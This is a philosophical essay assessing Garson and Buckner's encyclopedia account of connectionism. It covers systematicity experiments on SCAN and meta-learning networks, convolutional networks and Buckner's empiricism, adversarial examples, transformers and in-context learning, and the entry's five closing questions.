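In the most recent experiment that Garson and Buckner describe, Loula, Baroni and Lake (2018, *Rearranging the Familiar*) trained recurrent networks to translate commands such as "jump twice and walk" into sequences of actions. The commands come from SCAN, a set of 20,910 commands built from 13 words. In each test, they withheld every command containing a certain phrase, trained the network on the rest, and tried it on the withheld commands. The verbs in the table are "jump", "walk", "run" and "look", and each accuracy is averaged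 over five runs.

| Withheld phrase | Related phrases in training | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| "jump around right" | "jump around left", "walk around right" | 98.43% |
| any verb + "right" | "jump left", "walk around right" | 23.49% |
| any verb + "opposite right" | "jump opposite left", "walk right" | 47.62% |
| any verb + "around right" | "jump around left", "walk right" | 2.46% |

The network could extend "around right" to a new verb, but it could hardly ever work out "around right" from "around left" and "right". Examples of "look around right" solved the problem only gradually. Accuracy on "jump around right" reached about 70% with 64 of these examples and peaked with 512. A learner who had grasped the rule would not need hundreds of examples. Loula and colleagues concluded that the network was accumulating evidence about specific cases.

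Garson and Buckner make several mistakes in their account of this experiment. "Jump opposite left" means turn left twice and then jump once, but they say that "opposite" means the network should perform a command twice. The error may come from a loose phrase in the original paper that contradicts its list of commands. Their explanation of "around" is essentially right, since "jump around left" means turn left and then jump, with the whole sequence done four times.

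They also say that the networks did badly when test commands were longer or shorter than the training commands. Loula and colleagues divided the commands by phrase, not by length, though they remark that the network failed on short constructions as well as long ones. "Run right" was hard even though the training set included "run left", which is the same length. The test of length is in an earlier paper, Lake and Baroni's (2017) *Generalization without Systematicity*, which trained networks on commands that needed up to 22 actions and tested them on commands that needed 24 to 48. The best network got 20.8% right.

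A more serious mistake is the claim that success with "jump around right" qualifies as strong semantic systematicity. "Jump" had already appeared before "around", and "right" had already appeared after it, so every word was in a familiar position, which makes this weak systematicity by Hadley's definition. The test that withheld "around right" for all the verbs is much closer to the strong grade, because "right" never followed "around" in training. The network scored 2.46% on that test, so readers of the entry would wrongly think that networks had passed a test of strong systematicity.

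### Learning to be systematic

Garson and Buckner ended their account by asking whether people would make similar mistakes. Lake and Baroni (2023) gave people and networks the same test in *Human-like systematic generalization through a meta-learning neural network*. Twenty-five participants learned a tiny invented language whose sentences stand for rows of coloured circles. For example, "dax" means red, and "fep" repeats the preceding colour three times, so "dax fep" means red, red, red. After 14 examples, the participants had to interpret ten new instructions, and they answered correctly 80.7% of the time.

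Lake and Baroni trained a small transformer, the type of network behind current language models, on 100,000 different languages of this kind, each with four words for colours and three that rearrange or repeat them. For each language, the network received some examples along with a new instruction and had to produce the right circles. After training, its weights stayed fixed, so it had to work out each new test language from the examples alone. This is a form of meta-learning, or learning how to learn. The network averaged 82.4%, and its best version made no errors when it always gave its most likely answer. It also made some of the same mistakes as people, but this is less impressive because its training answers included human-like mistakes at about the human rate.

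A variant of the method also passed the SCAN tests that recurrent networks had failed. Its error rate was 0.04% with "around right" withheld and 0.06% with "opposite right" withheld, compared with 51.13% and 100% for an ordinary transformer. When "jump" appeared in training only by itself, the error rate was 0.22%. Vegner and colleagues describe that as a test of strong systematicity, though without embedded sentences. They warn that simple tricks can produce good scores on SCAN. On longer sequences, and on three types of new sentence structure in another benchmark, the method failed every time. Lake and Baroni class these as failures of productivity, the ability to keep building longer and more complex sentences, rather than systematicity. They claim to have answered Fodor and Pylyshyn, but they accept that their network cannot handle kinds of task it hasn't been trained on.

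*The dynamic interplay between in-context and in-weight learning* reports another success for meta-learning. Its network handled combinations of colours and animals that were missing from the examples. Like people, it did better when the examples came in blocks than when they were mixed.

In a later critique of Lake and Baroni's network, Woydt and colleagues found that 179 of its 200 validation languages used combinations of rules that had already occurred in training, with only the words and colours changed. The network got only 41%, 52% and 54% right on its three worst languages. They seem to have tested the version trained to copy human mistakes, which would explain some of these errors.

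Goodale and Mascarenhas avoided that difficulty by testing the version trained only on correct answers. They found failures on three levels:

- **Within one language.** They tried 100 random instructions with every pairing of words and colours. The network got 51 right under every pairing, 24 under only some, and 25 under none. It could interpret "A surround A after A thrice", but it gave the intended answer to "B surround A after A thrice" in only 1,993 of 4,320 pairings, or 46%.
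- **Between languages that differ only in their labels.** On that same instruction, when the colour that the examples showed only by itself was green, accuracy was 62%. When it was yellow, accuracy was 16%.
- **Between languages with different rules.** In training, the rules had produced between two and eight circles. The network couldn't learn to repeat a colour nine times, or just once, and it couldn't even copy such an answer when it was among the examples. A new network trained without rules of length four was unreliable on those too, though it had practised threes and fives.

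Never having produced so long an answer could explain the failure with nine, but not the failure with one or the trouble with yellow. Goodale and Mascarenhas didn't give people the same problems, so the comparison with humans rests on their confident guess that people would do better. It is hard to imagine a person who understands an instruction about green circles but not the same one about yellow circles.

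### Has anyone met the challenge?

Garson and Buckner wrote that "no one has met the challenge" of building a network that learns complex semantic processing and generalises to a full range of truly novel inputs. This is still true of networks trained on small, controlled languages. Lake and Baroni came closest, but the inputs their network failed on were barely novel.

Large language models are harder to judge. Their training text is full of sentences with "Mary" as the subject, so understanding "Mary loves John" is little evidence that they can recombine words. Vegner and colleagues argue that nobody can assess how well a model recombines words without knowing the contexts in which they appeared in its training text. Tests that use invented words, such as Lake and Baroni's, avoid this problem. According to Goodale and Mascarenhas, GPT-4 scored 58% on Lake and Baroni's task in 2023, but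 that score is a poor guide to the much stronger models of 2026.

Perfectly systematic behaviour alone would not prove radical connectionists right. Vegner and colleagues point out that Fodor and Pylyshyn's claim was about representations, so a counterexample would have to be a network that behaves systematically without having systematic representations. Today's language models don't seem to be counterexamples, because McCoy and colleagues found reusable parts in their internal representations.

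If the challenge is to explain why systematic minds are the rule, Garson and Buckner's sentence is better supported. Goodale and Mascarenhas imagine a language with only four sentences, which we could write as aRa, aRb, bRa and bRb. A mind that stored all four as a list would behave perfectly systematically, but the list wouldn't explain why every speaker has all four sentences rather than just three. Similarly, a network that passed every test would show that systematic networks are possible, but it wouldn't explain why all minds are systematic.

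Lake and Baroni suggest the beginnings of a connectionist answer. Children may become systematic through practice in learning and combining words, much as the network did, although they admit that the network's training was very unlike a child's. On this account, minds are generally systematic because all children get enough of the right practice. Fodor and Pylyshyn would presumably reply that some children get far less practice than others, yet none grows up able to think that John loves Mary but not that Mary loves John.

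## How the entry brings in deep learning

Most of the networks in the systematicity debate were small and learned artificial languages. In the last section of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, Garson and Buckner turn to much larger networks that do difficult practical work. Their lead example is DeepMind's AlphaZero, which learned chess, shogi (Japanese chess) and Go with essentially the same algorithm. Its designers gave it the rules but no human strategy, and it improved by playing against itself, including more than 100 million games of Go. It then soundly beat programs that relied on expert knowledge. Garson and Buckner report that some people saw this as the "death knell" for symbolic artificial intelligence.

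AlphaZero is an odd choice for that purpose because it is a hybrid system. Its network suggests moves and estimates who is winning, while a separate procedure searches through possible moves and replies, as chess programs have done for decades. Garson and Buckner don't mention the search, though Buckner fully describes the one in AlphaZero's predecessor, AlphaGo, in *Empiricism without Magic* (2018). He reports that with the search switched off, AlphaGo still won 85% of its games against Pachi, a strong program that simulated over 100,000 games per turn. So the networks account for most of AlphaGo's strength.

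### Depth, and a small convolutional network

Networks of the 1980s and early 1990s usually had one or two hidden layers, while deep networks have from five to several hundred. Garson and Buckner cite proofs that extra layers can make a network exponentially more powerful than a shallower one with the same number of units.

For example, suppose each unit's output is zero up to a threshold and then rises in a straight line. Two of these units can turn the numbers from 0 to 1 into a "tent", a graph that climbs to a peak at the midpoint and comes back down. If a second pair does the same to the first pair's output, the graph has two tents. Ten pairs in a row, or 20 units, give 512 tents, made up of 1,024 straight segments. With all 20 units side by side in one layer, the graph can have at most 21 segments.

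A network's power alone doesn't make a task easy to learn. Many hard tasks involve nuisance variation, differences in the input that don't affect the correct answer, such as an object's pose and size or the pitch of a voice. A chair produces very different pixels when seen from behind than from the front. Convolutional networks, the one design that Garson and Buckner explain in detail, deal with this variation by repeating three steps.

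Suppose an image is a single row of six pixels, where 0 is dark and 1 is bright. The first step, a filter, takes two neighbouring pixels at a time, multiplies the left one by −1 and the right one by +1, and adds the results. It gives 1 where dark changes to bright and 0 where nothing changes. The second step replaces negative numbers with zero. The third, called pooling, keeps only the largest value in a small region, here the second and third places.

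| Pixels | After the filter | Negatives removed | Pooled |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 0 0 1 1 1 | 0 0 1 0 0 | 0 0 1 0 0 | 1 |
| 0 0 1 1 1 1 | 0 1 0 0 0 | 0 1 0 0 0 | 1 |
| 0 1 1 1 1 1 | 1 0 0 0 0 | 1 0 0 0 0 | 0 |
| 1 1 1 0 0 0 | 0 0 −1 0 0 | 0 0 0 0 0 | 0 |

The edge moves by one pixel between the first two rows, but the pooled value stays the same. In the third row the edge has moved out of the region, so one round of pooling handles only small shifts. A real network has many filters and regions, and it repeats the three steps so that later layers can build lines from edges, shapes from lines and objects from shapes. A final layer assigns the labels.

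The design also reduces the number of weights. Connecting all six pixels to all five filter units would take 30 weights. If each unit connects to only two pixels, the number falls to 10, and if all five units share the same two weights, it falls to 2. Garson and Buckner explain the saving from small windows but leave out the sharing. The omission is unfortunate because sharing lets a network that has learned to detect an edge in one place detect it everywhere. Sharing is also an assumption about images that the designers built in, which matters for the argument about innate knowledge.

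### Locke's triangle

Buckner used these networks to defend empiricism, the view that knowledge comes from experience. John Locke had wondered how we acquire the general idea of a triangle when we only see particular triangles. The idea has to cover both equilateral and right-angled triangles, and Locke wrote that it must be "all and none of these at once". George Berkeley ridiculed this as a bundle of contradictions. He and David Hume proposed that we reason about one particular triangle and let it stand for the rest. This requires knowing which of its features to ignore and which other examples to consider, a skill Hume attributed to "a kind of magical faculty in the soul".

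In Buckner's account, the layers of a convolutional network do what Locke needed by converting each picture into forms that depend less and less on nuisance variation. Buckner calls this process transformational abstraction. The pooled value in our example is the same for two positions of the edge because it no longer records the exact position, so it doesn't represent the edge as being in both places. Similarly, a unit could respond to every triangle without representing contradictory angles. Buckner argues that the mind can also go the other way, from a category to suitable examples, as Hume's magical faculty was supposed to do.

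He claims only that abstraction is one component of intelligence, and that others may be necessary. He also limits his claim to how a learner forms its own categories, which is less than having concepts with public standards of correctness. A further difficulty is that networks that recognise chairs usually learn from photographs labelled by people, who have already decided which things belong together. Children get some labels too, but Locke wanted to know how anyone forms the category in the first place.

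### Innateness and the nativist reply

No serious empiricist now thinks the mind starts as a blank slate. Buckner therefore treats the dispute between empiricists and nativists as one about whether our categories come mostly from general learning mechanisms or from mechanisms specialised for particular subjects, such as grammar. Nativists, who favour the specialised kind, often appeal to the poverty of the stimulus. They argue that the sentences a child hears are compatible with many grammars, so the child needs innate guidance to find the right one.

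Garson and Buckner's paragraph on innateness, added in 2019, is balanced. They say that networks could weaken the nativist argument by learning supposedly innate knowledge from the input people get, but that it was too soon to tell whether they would. They also say that a nativist can use networks. Training might represent a species' evolution rather than a child's education, or a modeller might set the initial weights so that some knowledge is trivially easy to learn.

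Large language models have since provided strong evidence against the nativist claim that no amount of text could teach grammar to a learner without built-in grammatical knowledge. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (Millière and Buckner 2024) separates this claim from another, that children hear too little language to learn grammar without such knowledge. Models trained on trillions of words can't refute the second claim. The BabyLM challenge is more relevant because its entrants trained models on a small collection of text that included children's books and speech addressed to children. The winners did better on a standard test of syntax than some models trained on trillions of words. Millière and Buckner call these results tentative, and a nativist can add that text is already divided into words, while a baby has to find the words in a stream of sound.

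The entry gives Buckner's own argument just one sentence and clearly presents it as his. This is more restrained than the University of Houston (2018), which announced that such networks "suggest human knowledge stems from experience". But the section explains only one design in detail, the one his argument depends on, and cites no critic of it. The nativist case is in an earlier section, and the cross-reference to it is wrong. His view gets a little too much weight, which one sentence from an opponent would have corrected.

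### Memorising, explaining and fooling

Garson and Buckner acknowledge the weaknesses of deep networks. In one study they cite, Chiyuan Zhang and colleagues (2016) gave the pictures in a training set random labels, so that there was no pattern to learn. The networks memorised the labels anyway, and a network trained this way can only guess the labels of new pictures. Garson and Buckner infer that successful networks need methods that discourage memorising, such as dropout, which randomly switches off some units during training. The study doesn't support this very well. Such methods help networks generalise, but they don't explain why networks do so, since Zhang and colleagues found that networks could memorise random labels with these methods in use and generalise from correct labels without them.

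It is also hard to find out why a network made a particular decision. Some methods create an artificial picture that activates a chosen hidden unit as strongly as possible, to suggest what the unit detects, but many of these pictures look like nonsense. Other methods produce a heatmap of the parts of the input that most influenced the decision. Garson and Buckner conclude that it remained unclear what would count as an adequate explanation.

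Adversarial examples make such explanations more urgent. Some are ordinary photographs with changes that are too small for people to notice but make a network give a completely different answer. Ian Goodfellow and colleagues attributed this to small changes adding up. Suppose a unit receives 10,000 pixels through weights of either 0.01 or −0.01. If we brighten every pixel that has a positive weight by 0.02 and darken the others by 0.02, the unit's sum rises by 10,000 × 0.01 × 0.02 = 2, although no pixel looks different. (The entry's citation for this gives the date of Goodfellow's work on generating images, so it leads to the wrong paper.) The same altered photographs often fool other networks, including some with different designs and training sets.

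Other adversarial examples are "rubbish images", which look meaningless to people but which networks label with great confidence. They seem to show that networks see nothing like what we see. Garson and Buckner cite three studies that complicate this:

- Gamaleldin Elsayed and colleagues (2018) altered pictures in ways that also misled people who saw them only briefly.
- Zhenglong Zhou and Chaz Firestone (2019) showed people rubbish images with a choice of labels, and the participants were good at picking the network's label.
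- Andrew Ilyas and colleagues (2019) trained a network on altered pictures that carried the "wrong" labels. It then did far better than chance on normal photographs, so the alterations must have contained features that really do help to classify pictures.

Zhou and Firestone's result is weaker than it may sound, because guessing which label a machine would choose from a list is much easier than seeing the object for yourself. The studies do make it harder to call the networks' answers simply mistaken, but people and networks still seem to rely on different features.

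### Transformers and learning from one example

Garson and Buckner list text generation among the uses of deep learning, but they don't discuss the transformer, which researchers introduced in 2017. A transformer turns each word or piece of a word into a list of numbers. In a step called self-attention, it calculates how relevant the other words are to each word and mixes in information from the most relevant ones. This is how a transformer can identify what "it" refers to in a sentence. Most language models learn by predicting the next word.

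Transformers give reason to doubt the entry's remark that connectionist learning is "far from explaining" how a child can learn what a Segway is from a single example. A language model given a few English sentences with French translations, followed by a new English sentence, will translate the new one. This is called in-context learning, and it happens without any change in the weights. Researchers have traced part of this ability to components called induction heads. After "the cat sat on the mat. The cat", these heads attend to the word that followed the earlier "cat" and make "sat" more likely to come next. They can do the same with random sequences, so they aren't just reproducing common phrases.

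The philosopher Peter Carruthers wrote in 2002 that there were principled reasons why networks could not explain one-shot learning or structured thought. Rothschild (2026), in *The New Associationism*, calls that position "no longer plausible". He distinguishes slow learning during training from the fast processing of a trained network, and argues that the first can produce the second. The entry's remark is therefore out of date about what networks can do. It still has some force about children, because a child remembers the Segway a week later, while a model with fixed weights loses what it learned once the example is no longer in its input, unless it has a separate memory.

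Writing in June 2026, Rothschild lists solving Math Olympiad tests and writing poetry among the things that networks now do. Nobody can reasonably say that networks are limited to simple association. But we would need more evidence than a network's correct solutions to conclude that people solve such problems in the same way.

### The five closing questions

Garson and Buckner end with five questions for philosophers, the first of which is what explanations or justifications would resolve our worries about relying on deep networks. In mathematics we can sometimes have a justification without an explanation. If a network writes a proof that a computer can check step by step, mathematicians can trust the result without knowing how the network found it. A medical diagnosis has no equivalent check. Test scores are a poor substitute because the answers may have been in the training data. In the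 second part of their survey, Millière and Buckner note that GPT-4 did much worse on programming problems that were unlikely to have been in its training data.

They recommend experiments that change a network's internal activity. For example, researchers save the activity while a model processes "The capital of France is", then insert part of it while the model processes "The capital of Germany is". If the answer changes from Berlin to Paris, the inserted part carried the relevant information and the model used it. These experiments are better than heatmaps, but Millière and Buckner warn that the results can give some support to incompatible interpretations of the same network.

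Opinions differ on whether deep networks can explain biological cognition and what kind of explanation they offer. The mammalian cortex inspired the design of convolutional networks, and Buckner thinks they depict part of its actual mechanism. Neuroscience had little influence on the design of transformers, yet some predict activity in the brain's language areas very well. That may only be because transformers and the brain track the same features of sentences. Millière and Buckner call language models "inefficient but useful tools" for building partial models of human language processing. Rothschild avoids the issue of mechanism and compares only the general form of learning. *Digging deeper with deep learning?* concludes that whether networks provide understanding depends on what we mean by it and how people use them.

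Similar scores don't settle whether a model has the same ability as a person. Michal Kosinski found that GPT-3 did about as well as nine-year-olds on stories that test whether someone can recognise a false belief. Tomer Ullman then made small changes to the stories, and performance fell sharply. Errors can mislead too. When people lose track of a long sentence, we don't conclude that they don't know grammar.

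The third question was whether breakthroughs in language processing would improve our understanding of systematicity. They came quickly. In 2024 Millière and Buckner credited language models with "islands of strongly systematic behavior". Models have improved greatly since, but better performance doesn't explain why all human minds are systematic.

Garson and Buckner also ask whether deep learning changes the conflict between radical connectionists and classicists, who defend symbols. Millière (2024), in *Philosophy of Cognitive Science in the Age of Deep Learning*, thinks it does. Transformers can keep track of which value belongs to which variable, but variables and values are only partly independent, and transformers lack the fully separate memory slots of a computer. He argues that if classicists count this as a language of thought, their hypothesis loses most of its content. McCoy and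 colleagues later found reusable parts in language models, which also fits a view between the two extremes.

The last question is whether AlphaZero vindicates empiricism about reasoning. Buckner defends a "moderately empiricist" position in *From Deep Learning to Rational Machines* (2023). *Imagination is a Powerful Deceiver* (2025), a commentary on the book, gives the position's name as DoGMA, short for "Domain General Modular Architecture". On this view, the mind has separate modules for faculties such as memory and imagination, none of them specialised for a particular subject.

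Rothschild draws a narrower conclusion. He points out that networks learn to predict words, remove noise from images and judge positions in games by much the same method, the gradual correction of errors. He thinks this supports associationism, the view that we learn by gradually adjusting associations in response to experience. But a general method of learning can work alongside innate biases about number, space or other minds, and he thinks the extent of those biases in people is an open question.

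Rothschild's caution seems right, especially about AlphaZero. Its designers supplied the rules and the search procedure, and its network learned by predicting which moves the search would favour and who would win. It also needed more than 300 times as much practice as someone would get by playing ten games of Go a day for eighty years, which is 292,000 games. People must make up the difference with innate structure or knowledge from the rest of their lives, and AlphaZero's success is no evidence of which they use.
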